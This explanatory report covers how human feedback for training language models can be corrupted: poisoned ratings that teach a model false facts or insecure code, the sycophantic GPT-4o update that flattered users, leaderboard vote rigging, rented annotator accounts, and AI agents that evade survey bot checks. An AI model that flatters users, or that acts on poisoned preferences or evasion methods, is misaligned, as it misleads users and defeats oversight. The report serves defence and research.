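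A simplified calculation shows why an even chance suits the attacker. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. Measured on the log-odds of the false answer, a thumbs-up for it pushes with a strength proportional to $1-p$, and a thumbs-down for the true answer with a strength proportional to $p$. The average push from one prompt is therefore proportional to

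$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$$

Each prompt has the most effect when $p$, the chance that the model gives the false answer, is one half. If $p$ were one in a hundred, the effect would be about a twenty-fifth as large. In tests, the coin-flip prompts produced the attacker's answer 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B, the model used for the main experiments.

Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback. Besides the invented animal, they tried false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and code containing the setting `verify=False`. That setting turns off the check that a program is talking to the real website, which could let someone intercept the data.

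| Attacker's goal | Chosen when offered two options | Produced in reply to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Say a wag is a real animal, coin toss only | 51% (5% before) | Little or no effect |
| Say a wag is a real animal, with the question added | 65% (5% before) | Little or no effect |
| Repeat false financial news | 81% (34% before) | Little or no effect |
| Write insecure code | 53% | 60% |

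The column for two options makes the attack look more effective than it was, because the test was much like the training. The poisoned prompts also offered the model two sentences and rewarded it for picking one. When the researchers asked about the animal or the news directly, the model gave its old answers, even in runs with up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

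The code result is more worrying because it persisted when the questions were open-ended. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. This fits the earlier experiments in which it was easy to make a model give harmful answers by poisoning preference data, but hard to make it complain about AI.

They also varied the amount of honest feedback. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. This is the closest existing work to the missing experiment on preference data, but it used single ratings instead of paired comparisons. The clean ratings also covered unrelated subjects, so none of them contradicted the false news.

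Switching from KTO to DPO weakened the attack considerably, to a reported effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable. They built the feedback logs themselves and never submitted ratings to a live product. They also didn't test whether a filter could remove the poisoned prompts, although a prompt that dictates both possible replies and asks for a coin toss should be fairly easy to spot. The poisoned models scored about as well as before on a short general-knowledge test, so that test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

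### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a model used by the public got worse without any attacker. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

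The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings may not have been the only cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

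Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. An invented example shows how several harmless-looking signals can add up to a bad one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals prefers the flattering answer by 0.4. If one new signal gets 35% of the total weight, the honest answer still leads:

$$0.65\times0.6-0.35\times0.4=0.25$$

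If both new signals get 35%, the main signal has only 30% left, and the flattering answer wins:

$$0.30\times0.6-0.70\times0.4=-0.10$$

Reinforcement learning follows the total, so the model would now learn to flatter.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Results were generally good on offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with those of users on the old one. Using these ratings meant that the trial partly favoured the same behaviour that training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

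The episode is good evidence that ratings can change a deployed model. It is much weaker evidence that a small group could do the same, because many ordinary users preferred agreeable answers. An attacker trying to change ChatGPT's general tone would have to outweigh those users' ratings.

### Rigging a public ranking

Votes can also influence models through public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking using the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula as in reward modelling. It reveals the two models' names only after the vote, so anyone who wants to favour a particular model has to recognise it first.

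Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found it easy to identify the anonymous models in the Arena. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time in their tests, but the Arena discards votes when a reply reveals a name. So they collected 50 replies from each of 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words that appeared. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised a target model with over 95% accuracy. Prompts about mathematics or in languages other than English worked particularly well. Building the detector cost about 440 dollars.

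In a simulation using past voting records, the attacker voted only when the detector identified the target, so most prompts led to no vote.

| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, wasted fewer prompts by voting in every battle, including those without the target model. If the target ranks just below a rival, a false vote for a third model against that rival lowers the rival's score, and the target may overtake it. Even a vote between two other models can matter, because it changes how much the rival's past wins over them count.

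In a simulation with 1.7 million past votes and 129 models, 20,000 rigged votes raised a target model by about ten places in the ranking on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on battles that included the target. Smaller gains took only hundreds of votes. In this main simulation, the attacker knew the models' names. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the attacker used a classifier to guess the names, and the better of two strategies still raised the target by five places on average.

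An attacker can change a model's leaderboard rank without casting a dishonest vote. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who wrote prompts in a language that suited their favourite model, then voted for whichever answer was better. Prompting in Croatian lifted Llama-3.1-8B from 38th to 23rd place. Some models changed rank with as few as 500 extra prompts in a dataset of about 100,000 votes, though the largest gains took up to 10,000. Submitting copies of carefully chosen rival models also helped, and combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

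Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulations needed to rig a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its number of votes. A leaderboard with five million votes should therefore take about 50 times as many manipulations to rig as one with 100,000. Unlike the unrelated clean ratings in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, honest leaderboard votes concern the same models as the false votes and directly oppose them. A small share of votes may still change the top places when the leading models have similar scores. In a study covered by The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing less than 0.3% of ratings changed the winner on most platforms.

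### From the leaderboard back to the model

A rigged ranking misleads customers and can also affect what developers build. Companies test unreleased models on the Arena under codenames. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, each model stays on the Arena until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating, unless the company withdraws it. The company then receives the results privately, along with conversation data to help improve its models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors' feedback can influence "which models move forward".

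An attacker might need only a few false votes at this stage. Suppose a company compares two versions of a model against similar opponents, with 1,000 votes each, and one wins 52% of the time and the other 50%. Adding 42 false wins to the weaker version would put it ahead. The attacker couldn't train a detector on an unreleased model in advance, but could collect samples of its writing during voting, when the site reveals its codename after each vote. A sensible company would also run its own tests before choosing.

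Developers already tune models to win these votes. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customised for human preference. Researchers cited by The Decoder also found that the site showed models from Google and OpenAI more often than others, which gave those companies more user data. The operators rejected the study's conclusions and said in their reply that testing 50 versions in advance added only about 11 points to a model's score, an advantage that disappeared as new votes came in. Even when new honest votes correct a lucky result, they can't undo a decision the developer has already made.

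Votes can also enter training directly. In October 2026, Arena announced that it had used five million votes, together with rubrics, to train image models. One of these, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. A vote rigged to improve a model's rank could therefore also become a corrupted preference pair, even if the voter cared only about the leaderboard.

### What the defences cost an attacker

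Huang and colleagues worked with the Arena's operators, who said they knew of no attempts at manipulation at the time. The site already used Cloudflare's bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. The operators were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. The current FAQ still invites people to vote as often as they like.

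The researchers estimate the attacker's cost as

$$\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ is the number allowed per account, and the three $c$ terms are the costs of an account, an action and the detector. Moving from second to first took 45,000 prompts. With a limit of 100 per account, the attacker would need 450 accounts. If the site also refused repeated prompts, each new one would need its own detector at about 2.20 dollars, or 99,000 dollars in total. That estimate may be too high, however, because the classifier built by Min and colleagues identified about 79% of replies correctly on prompts it hadn't seen before.

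Watching for odd voting patterns helps against clumsy attackers, but both groups found that mixing in normal-looking votes made detection much harder. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results, but even with a strict version, their best attack strategies still gained at least six places. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Croatian questions would count for less. They also tried giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The largest gain from submitting copies then fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly.

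Operators can correct some honest biases more easily than deliberate rigging. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in one new format favoured the answer on the left, and the site adjusted its calculations to compensate. This works because the bias follows a pattern the operators can measure. Someone rigging votes can change tactics once the operators start correcting for the old ones.

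Random sampling may be the cheapest protection for a laboratory that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One person giving a rating every minute could submit 200 in under four hours. If the laboratory uses only one rating in a thousand, the attacker needs to submit about 200,000 to get 200 into training, which would take 2,000 accounts rating 100 answers each. Sampling protects much less if the laboratory deliberately collects extra ratings on rare topics, because the attacker may have submitted most of the ratings on those topics.

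After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release. It also planned to let some volunteers try models earlier. These changes should catch a model that has become too agreeable, but a test for sycophancy wouldn't detect a preference for insecure code. In its longer account, OpenAI didn't mention a cap on one person's influence or a check for organised rating.

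Tests before release also need data that the attacker can't reach. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes a system that improves an AI agent by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model's weights. Poisoned training feedback repeatedly produced instructions containing the attacker's rule, but none beat the existing instructions on clean test data. When 5% or more of the test answers were also poisoned, the system adopted the rule and kept it. A laboratory could make the same mistake if it uses user ratings both to train a new model and to decide whether that model is better.

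## Can a company know who is doing the labelling?

A vendor can usually establish whose identity documents were used to open an account. Finding out who is using the account now is much harder, as is telling whether that person is choosing the answers or copying them from a chatbot. The earlier estimates of the effort behind an attack counted accounts, but an attacker who controls many accounts needs far fewer people than accounts.

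### One person with many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about networks of computers whose only information about one another comes from messages. Such networks often give the same job to several machines as a safeguard, but this fails if one owner secretly controls them all. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pass as several, except under conditions that no large system could realistically meet.

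A laboratory that asks several annotators about the same pair relies on a similar safeguard. Suppose three accounts judge each pair and the majority decides. An attacker who controls 5% of all accounts would have a majority on fewer than 1% of pairs, but one who controls a third of them would have a majority on about 26%.

Without an authority, the only direct proof that two names belong to two parties is a task that one party couldn't do alone. Douceur considered tasks that use up computing power, storage or communication capacity. For annotators, the nearest equivalent is working time. Let $\rho$ be the attacker's resources divided by those of the weakest honest participant. The attacker can then pass as at least

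$$g=\lfloor\rho\rfloor$$

participants, where the brackets mean rounding down. If a vendor sets a test that its slowest honest annotator needs an hour to finish, someone who can finish it in twelve minutes can take it under five names.

Even this limit holds only if everybody takes the test at the same time. Vendors admit people as they apply, so one person could take the test under a new name every day. Requiring recommendations from existing annotators doesn't solve the problem, because if a newcomer needs three people to vouch for them, three dishonest annotators can let in as many false identities as they like.

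Douceur also showed that a system that can survive a share $\varphi$ of bad accounts can survive only a share $\varphi/g$ of bad people if each of them runs $g$ accounts. In the earlier example, a PPO attack needed 500 accounts on a project of 10,000 contractors, so fifty people with ten accounts each would be enough. Each person would have to produce 1,000 labels a day. That is hard to do by hand, which gives the project some protection, but it is easy with an AI agent.

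A vendor can act as the central authority, and most try to. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person process. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Vendors rely on phone companies, governments and banks for much of this. Douceur warned that a system relying on someone else's identity scheme can lose its protection when that scheme changes for unrelated reasons.

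### What each check establishes

Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as updated in July 2024, covers most of the usual checks. Workers give a name, address and phone number, and some must show a government identity document. A screening company may supply a picture, and a payment company may supply a taxpayer number. The platform automatically records details of the worker's device and the IP address, which gives a rough location. Outlier has since added face videos, and on some projects it records the screen.

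| Check | What passing it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Somebody with access to that number took part in the sign-up | Who that was, and how many numbers they have |
| Identity document | The applicant has a genuine document or a convincing image of one | Whether the applicant is the person named on it |
| Tax and payment details | The money goes to an account with a name and a tax number | Who earned it |
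| Live selfie or face video | Somebody who looks like the photo on the document was at the camera | Who works once the camera is off |
| Device and network signals | The device and its apparent location fit the account | Who is at the keyboard, and sometimes where they really are |
| Monitoring during work | How somebody types, how fast they work and which windows they open | That person's name, and why they preferred answer A |

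The first four mostly concern the person who opened the account. Outlier's policy allows it to share personal information with clients to show that it confirmed a worker's identity before the work began. A laboratory that receives this assurance still doesn't know who did the work.

Comparing an applicant's face video with their identity document shows whether the document is theirs. The vendor can also compare the video with every other face on the platform to check whether the applicant already has an account, but this search makes many more mistakes. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, an honest newcomer to a platform with 900,000 people has a 59% chance of matching at least one stranger, so the vendor needs a second check before it rejects anybody. The search also can't detect one person who controls accounts opened by forty different people, because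 each account has a different face.

Monitoring is the only check in the table that continues through the working day. According to Volný's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026), terms that Outlier published in August 2026 provide for about one screenshot a minute on selected projects, and sometimes video. The screenshots could show a chatbot open in another window, but not who was typing.

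### The trade in accounts

Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent annotators' accounts. The company members mentioned most often was Outlier. It pays the customary rate in each country, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn much more through an account registered in Canada or Italy. Some workers buy such an account, while others use someone else's and split the pay with the owner.

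The reporters posed as "Bartolome", using a Spanish phone number, and heard from a man with a Kenyan number who called himself Felix. He wanted a Spanish resident's details to open an Outlier account that he could use or perhaps sell. He said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work, but he was trying to recruit a partner and had good reason to exaggerate. The reporters stopped when Outlier's system asked for photo identification, so they never learned whether the account would have passed.

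The reporters also tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan asked for 70 dollars, then another 30 for an extra he said they needed, then another 50. They paid the first two sums and received nothing. An estimate of the trade based on the number of advertisements will therefore include some accounts that don't exist.

The evidence for renting is better. The reporters used a second alias, "Tudor", to offer 40% of an account's earnings to somebody who would do the work. Six people from Kenya replied. One showed a Canadian account he had worked from the week before and said its owner gave him 50%. Another sent images of projects he had done on an Italian account. Images can be faked, but both men were describing ordinary jobs to a possible employer rather than boasting about how many accounts they could supply.

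A man called Mugo, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why. If he was telling the truth, Outlier can detect a large group of linked accounts without revealing its method to the person running them. But it would also mean that one person had collected 40 accounts before Outlier blocked them. At 100 labels a day each, those accounts could have produced 4,000 labels in one day, nearly twice as many as Rando and Tramèr corrupted in their 5% attack.

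AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the people who do the work. Outlier didn't answer directly. It said every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" and investigates suspicious accounts. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany said the company had begun banning many more people.

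Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups sold access to real and fake training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had been fighting duplicate and fraudulent accounts for years. Nobody has published a count of how many working accounts are used by someone other than the person the company thinks it hired.

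Nearly everyone in these reports wanted better pay. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some labellers also keep several accounts in case a vendor suspends one. People bought and sold worker accounts in online survey research too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, and colleagues investigated who was behind the bad data from suspicious Mechanical Turk accounts. When shown objects such as an aubergine, 96% of the problem respondents used the Indian English name instead of the American one. In video interviews, the supposed bots turned out to be people abroad who wanted the money and often spoke little English.

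An attacker could use the same market even if nobody else in it were hostile. Somebody who runs a team like Mugo's could tell its members that the client wants answers mentioning a certain company, and they would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The attack could also go unnoticed, because a vendor that discovers a rented account will reasonably assume the motive was pay. It may then close the account without checking its labels for a pattern, and the labels could stay in the dataset.

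### Is a person doing the work?

In the 2023 study of Mechanical Turk by Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL, workers who used AI had to copy text to and from a chatbot themselves. AI agents can now read the page, choose an answer and click. Most published tests of ways to detect these agents were done on online surveys, not annotation platforms.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that could complete a whole survey using OpenAI's o4-mini, a model now several generations old. One part of the agent read the questions and entered the answers with human-like typing and mouse movements. The other part gave the model an invented age, income and education, along with its earlier answers, so that it stayed consistent. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, which use simple questions to catch people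 who aren't reading. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

The agent also adjusted how much it appeared to know to suit the person it was playing. It named 95.5% of American state capitals correctly as somebody with a postgraduate degree, but only 30% as somebody who hadn't finished high school. Its overall score of 75% was still too high for an ordinary respondent, so implausible knowledge remains a possible sign that an agent is answering. This sign would be of little use with annotators whom a vendor hires for their expertise.

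Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than going undetected on a platform that follows each account over time, checks its device and looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. They also say that nobody can reproduce Westwood's test because he withheld the code. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. Their first objection is still sound, and it also applies to annotation vendors, which see far more of each worker's behaviour than a single survey records.

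Prolific's own study suggests the problem is small. Retraction Watch reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, it correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But when a test makes no mistakes in $n$ tries, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, so the detector might wrongly flag up to about 2.4% of human responses. That is more than the share it flagged at the 12 companies, so the trial can't rule out that all of those flags were mistakes.

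The newest evidence is independent of Prolific and more worrying. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, several AI agents, and respondents from seven online platforms. Five of the tests caught many agents while failing fewer than 2% of the people surveyed in person. These tests used typing patterns, questions that an AI answers suspiciously well, instructions in text that only a machine would notice (two tests), and the score from an automatic bot check.

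Failing any one of the five counted as a sign of AI. By that rule, 2.4% of the people seen in person failed, and so did every commercial agent that had only simple instructions. If the tests catch all AI responses and wrongly flag 2.4% of human ones online too, the true share of AI on a platform is

$$\frac{\text{share failing}-0.024}{1-0.024}$$

The last column applies this correction to the results.

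| Platform | Failed at least one of the five tests | Implied share of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 18% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% | 40% |

The corrected figures may be too high, because people working alone at home sometimes paste text or look things up, and either can make them fail a test. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Prolific's result in the table is also statistically indistinguishable from the result for people seen in person.

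Zhang and colleagues invited experts to build agents that could complete a survey without being detected. The six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey were caught every time. A seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money.

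That conclusion doesn't carry over to expert annotation. At the average of 95 dollars an hour that Mercor reports, 22.5 minutes of work pays about 36 dollars, nearly six times what the agent cost. A saboteur also doesn't need to make a profit. The vendor's main advantage is that it can change its tests, because the agent's evasion depended on advance knowledge of them. This supports the instructions to OpenAI's contractors, which forbid reviewers to tell workers what made them suspicious.

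Typing patterns were the most effective single test, but they can't be checked when the task only requires a rater to click on A or B. Asking for a written reason helps, and Outlier does this on some projects. In instructions quoted by La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, raters choose the better of two answers and explain why. However, a worker who asks a chatbot for its opinion and types the explanation in their own words would still type like a human. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers. When a person helped the agent called Atlas, it failed in only two thirds of runs, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure.

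### What stronger checks cost

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over the checks on workers at Outlier. Two went to the Austrian authorities and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to AFP's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026) reports noyb's allegation that up to 19 trackers monitor people while they work, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris group that studies this kind of work, found that the records could be turned into a video replay of a whole session. noyb also alleges that workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company called Persona, sometimes repeatedly and without explanation.

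Scale called the claims unfounded. According to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says that workers know about and consent to its practices, and that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people correctly. Scale describes screen recording as a separate tool that contributors on certain projects switch on themselves. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. SocialMag's *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d’Outlier* notes that the technical findings come from the sessions the complainants examined and aren't a full audit of the platform.

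Some of the disputed practices have little to do with security. According to noyb, trackers from Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn receive workers' IP addresses and contact details. It is hard to see how sharing this data helps Scale discover who is labelling, so a regulator could probably forbid it without making an attack easier. Keystroke records are more relevant to security, because typing patterns were the best test that Zhang and colleagues found.

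The repeated face videos are the hardest case. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* reports that noyb considers the biometric checks completely disproportionate and objects, among other things, to their irregular timing. Yet an unannounced check is one of the few ways to find out whether the account's owner is still the one working. If a vendor checks each account on a random 5% of working days, and anyone other than the owner always fails, a rented account has a 36% chance of going undetected for 20 working days. A fixed monthly appointment would be easier on honest workers, but the owner of a rented account could turn up for it.

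Collecting this material also creates a security risk. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the data stolen from Mercor in 2026 appear to include identity documents and recordings of users' faces and voices. Criminals could use such recordings to impersonate the workers, perhaps to open accounts with other vendors, and workers can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Outlier's terms allow it to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the service, according to Volný, so a breach could also expose the documents of people who no longer work there.

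Stronger checks also remove honest people. A test that wrongly flags 2.4% of humans would flag about 240 people on a project with 10,000 honest contractors. If the vendor repeated it every month and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about a quarter of them at least once within a year. Losing the work would hurt many of them financially. The 35 European workers interviewed by the DiPLab researchers earned an average of 1,214 euros a month from Outlier, and many got at least 70% of their income there, according to La Nación. A vendor can reduce the harm by having a person investigate each failed test instead of treating it as grounds for dismissal.

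Barring whole countries is cheaper for the vendor but much less fair, and it may also increase the trade in accounts. Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, left Kenya in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch suggests this may be why so many of the people who answered its advertisement were Kenyan. They were experienced annotators who no longer had a legitimate way to do the same work.

### Less intrusive ways to know

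Vendors could reduce account renting without surveillance by paying the same rate for the same task everywhere. A Kenyan worker would then gain little from using a Canadian account. People without permission to work might still rent accounts, but with fewer people renting for the pay, a group of 40 linked accounts would stand out more and deserve more suspicion. Vendors would have to give up the savings they now make by paying less in poorer countries. They could also stop offering bonuses for unrealistic amounts of work. One of the DiPLab researchers told Reuters that Outlier had offered bonuses of 100 to 200 dollars for 200 tasks in 24 hours. That requires finishing a task about every seven minutes without sleep, which is easiest for someone who shares the account or uses a chatbot.

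Proof-of-personhood credentials would let a worker show that they are a real person with only one account, without giving the vendor an identity document. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks the person once and puts a secret number $k$ on their phone. When the person signs up with vendor $v$, the phone calculates a tag

$$t=F(k,v)$$

and a cryptographic proof that $k$ comes from a genuine credential, without revealing $k$. The same person always produces the same tag for the same vendor, so a second account would be obvious. Different vendors receive different tags and can't combine their records. A breach would expose tags instead of passports and faces.

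The vendor would still need a name and tax number to pay the worker, so the worker wouldn't be anonymous. The separate tags would also let a worker banned for sabotage at one vendor start again at another. Like a verified account, a credential shows that a person exists but not that the person is doing the work, since its owner could lend it to somebody else for half the pay. The scheme also depends on the issuer giving each person only one credential, the problem that Douceur left unsolved.

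A supervised workplace deals with more of these problems at once. Staff check each worker at the door, and the worker uses a company computer with no access to outside chatbots. One person can't work at two desks at the same time, so the arrangement meets Douceur's requirement that the authority test everyone simultaneously. It also needs less software on workers' own computers and no face videos, although a guard and a locked-down computer are still surveillance.

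But offices are expensive, and they exclude people who can't travel to them. A vendor would struggle to gather specialists in Icelandic tax law or rare diseases in one office. A laboratory might therefore use supervised staff only for its most sensitive data, such as examples of when to refuse a dangerous request. The site manager would become a more powerful insider, because they could instruct everyone in the room at once. A guard at the door also wouldn't stop an annotator who comes in under their own name and deliberately picks the worse answer.

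## Do test questions and reputation scores catch dishonest annotators?

Test questions and reputation scores cheaply catch annotators who click at random or paste in nonsense. They rarely catch someone who labels most items honestly and corrupts a chosen few, because almost all of these tools score an annotator by an average over many labels, and a few corrupted labels hardly change that average.

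### Questions with known answers

A gold question is a task whose answer the company already knows, hidden among ordinary tasks. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings on Figure Eight, a labelling platform. New workers took a quiz of ten gold questions, and after that each page of ten tasks contained one. To stay trusted, a worker had to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% of them right.

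That is enough to stop random clicking. Someone who tosses a coin between two answers has about a 1 in 750 chance of getting at least 70% of 60 gold questions right. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. The rule comes from research on tasks such as guessing prices, and it implies that 60 gold questions suit someone who labels 3,600 items.

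Good gold questions are expensive because experts usually write the answers and the company pays annotators for work that adds nothing to the dataset. The questions also need clear answers and must look like the ordinary tasks around them.

Test questions, or gold questions, are harder to choose for preference pairs because reasonable people disagree about which answer is better. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the pairs on which a trained reward model is most certain. In most of the six public datasets checked, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. In an experiment with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, those who got every gold question right were also more accurate on the other pairs than those who missed one. The gap was smaller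 when the test questions were obvious instructions such as "Please select the first option". The paper also suggests that realistic gold questions influence how people work, but the experiment mainly shows that they separate good annotators from bad ones better than obvious instructions do.

### A second person's opinion

A company can have someone re-check a sample of finished work instead of writing gold questions. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes arranging workers in layers under a supervisor, so the supervisor doesn't have to check everybody. It assumes the tasks have objective answers.

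When a question has no objective answer, a reviewer learns little from a single disagreement. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer answer A. A careful annotator and a careful reviewer will agree only 58% of the time, while an annotator who tosses a coin will agree with the reviewer 50% of the time. To catch 80% of coin-tossers while wrongly accusing 5% of careful annotators, the company would have to review about 240 such pairs of answers for each annotator. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, therefore propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves. This allows for unusual tastes, but it would miss a saboteur who consistently prefers the answer that praises Shell.

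### Estimating everyone's errors at once

If several people label the same items, a company can estimate how reliable each of them is without knowing any of the correct answers. The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which was written with errors in patient records in mind. The method alternates between using the current guesses about the true answers to estimate each rater's error rates and using those error rates to improve the guesses. Toloka, a labelling platform, includes it in its open software library.

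The full model gives each rater a confusion matrix, which records how often they give each response for each true answer. The matrix can show, for example, that someone lets harmful replies through but never marks a safe one as harmful. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a simpler "one-coin" version, in which each rater has a single accuracy $a$ whatever the true answer is. The table shows one round of the one-coin version on four invented preference pairs, starting from the share of votes for A.

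| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Starting chance that A is better | Chance after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 100% | 89% |
| 2 | A | A | B | 67% | 81% |
| 3 | B | B | A | 33% | 19% |
| 4 | B | A | A | 67% | 68% |

To estimate a rater's accuracy, average the chances that their four answers are right. Rater 1 voted A, A, B and B, so the estimate is

$$a_1=\frac{1+0.67+0.67+0.33}{4}=0.67$$

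The same calculation gives 0.75 for rater 2 and 0.58 for rater 3. Next, turn each accuracy into odds, $a/(1-a)$, which come to 2, 3 and 1.4. For each pair, multiply the odds of the raters who chose A and divide by the odds of those who chose B. For pair 2, this gives

$$\frac{2\times3}{1.4}=4.3$$

or an 81% chance that A is better, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Repeating the first step with the new chances changes the three accuracies to 0.71, 0.80 and 0.49. Rater 3's vote now counts for almost nothing. The method keeps alternating until the numbers settle, and in practice it needs far more than four pairs.

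If a rater's accuracy falls well below one half, the formula treats their vote as evidence for the opposite answer. A saboteur who reverses 90% of labels is as useful to the company as an honest rater who is right 90% of the time. This is why *Blackbox data poisoning attacks on crowdsourcing* describes workers as easy to detect if they answer at random or always contradict everyone else.

The method needs several people to label the same pairs, so it costs two or three times as much as collecting one label per pair. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two assumptions the method makes, that each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that annotators make their mistakes independently. The first assumption fails when an attacker targets particular prompts, and the second fails when a group coordinates its answers.

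### From test results to a reputation

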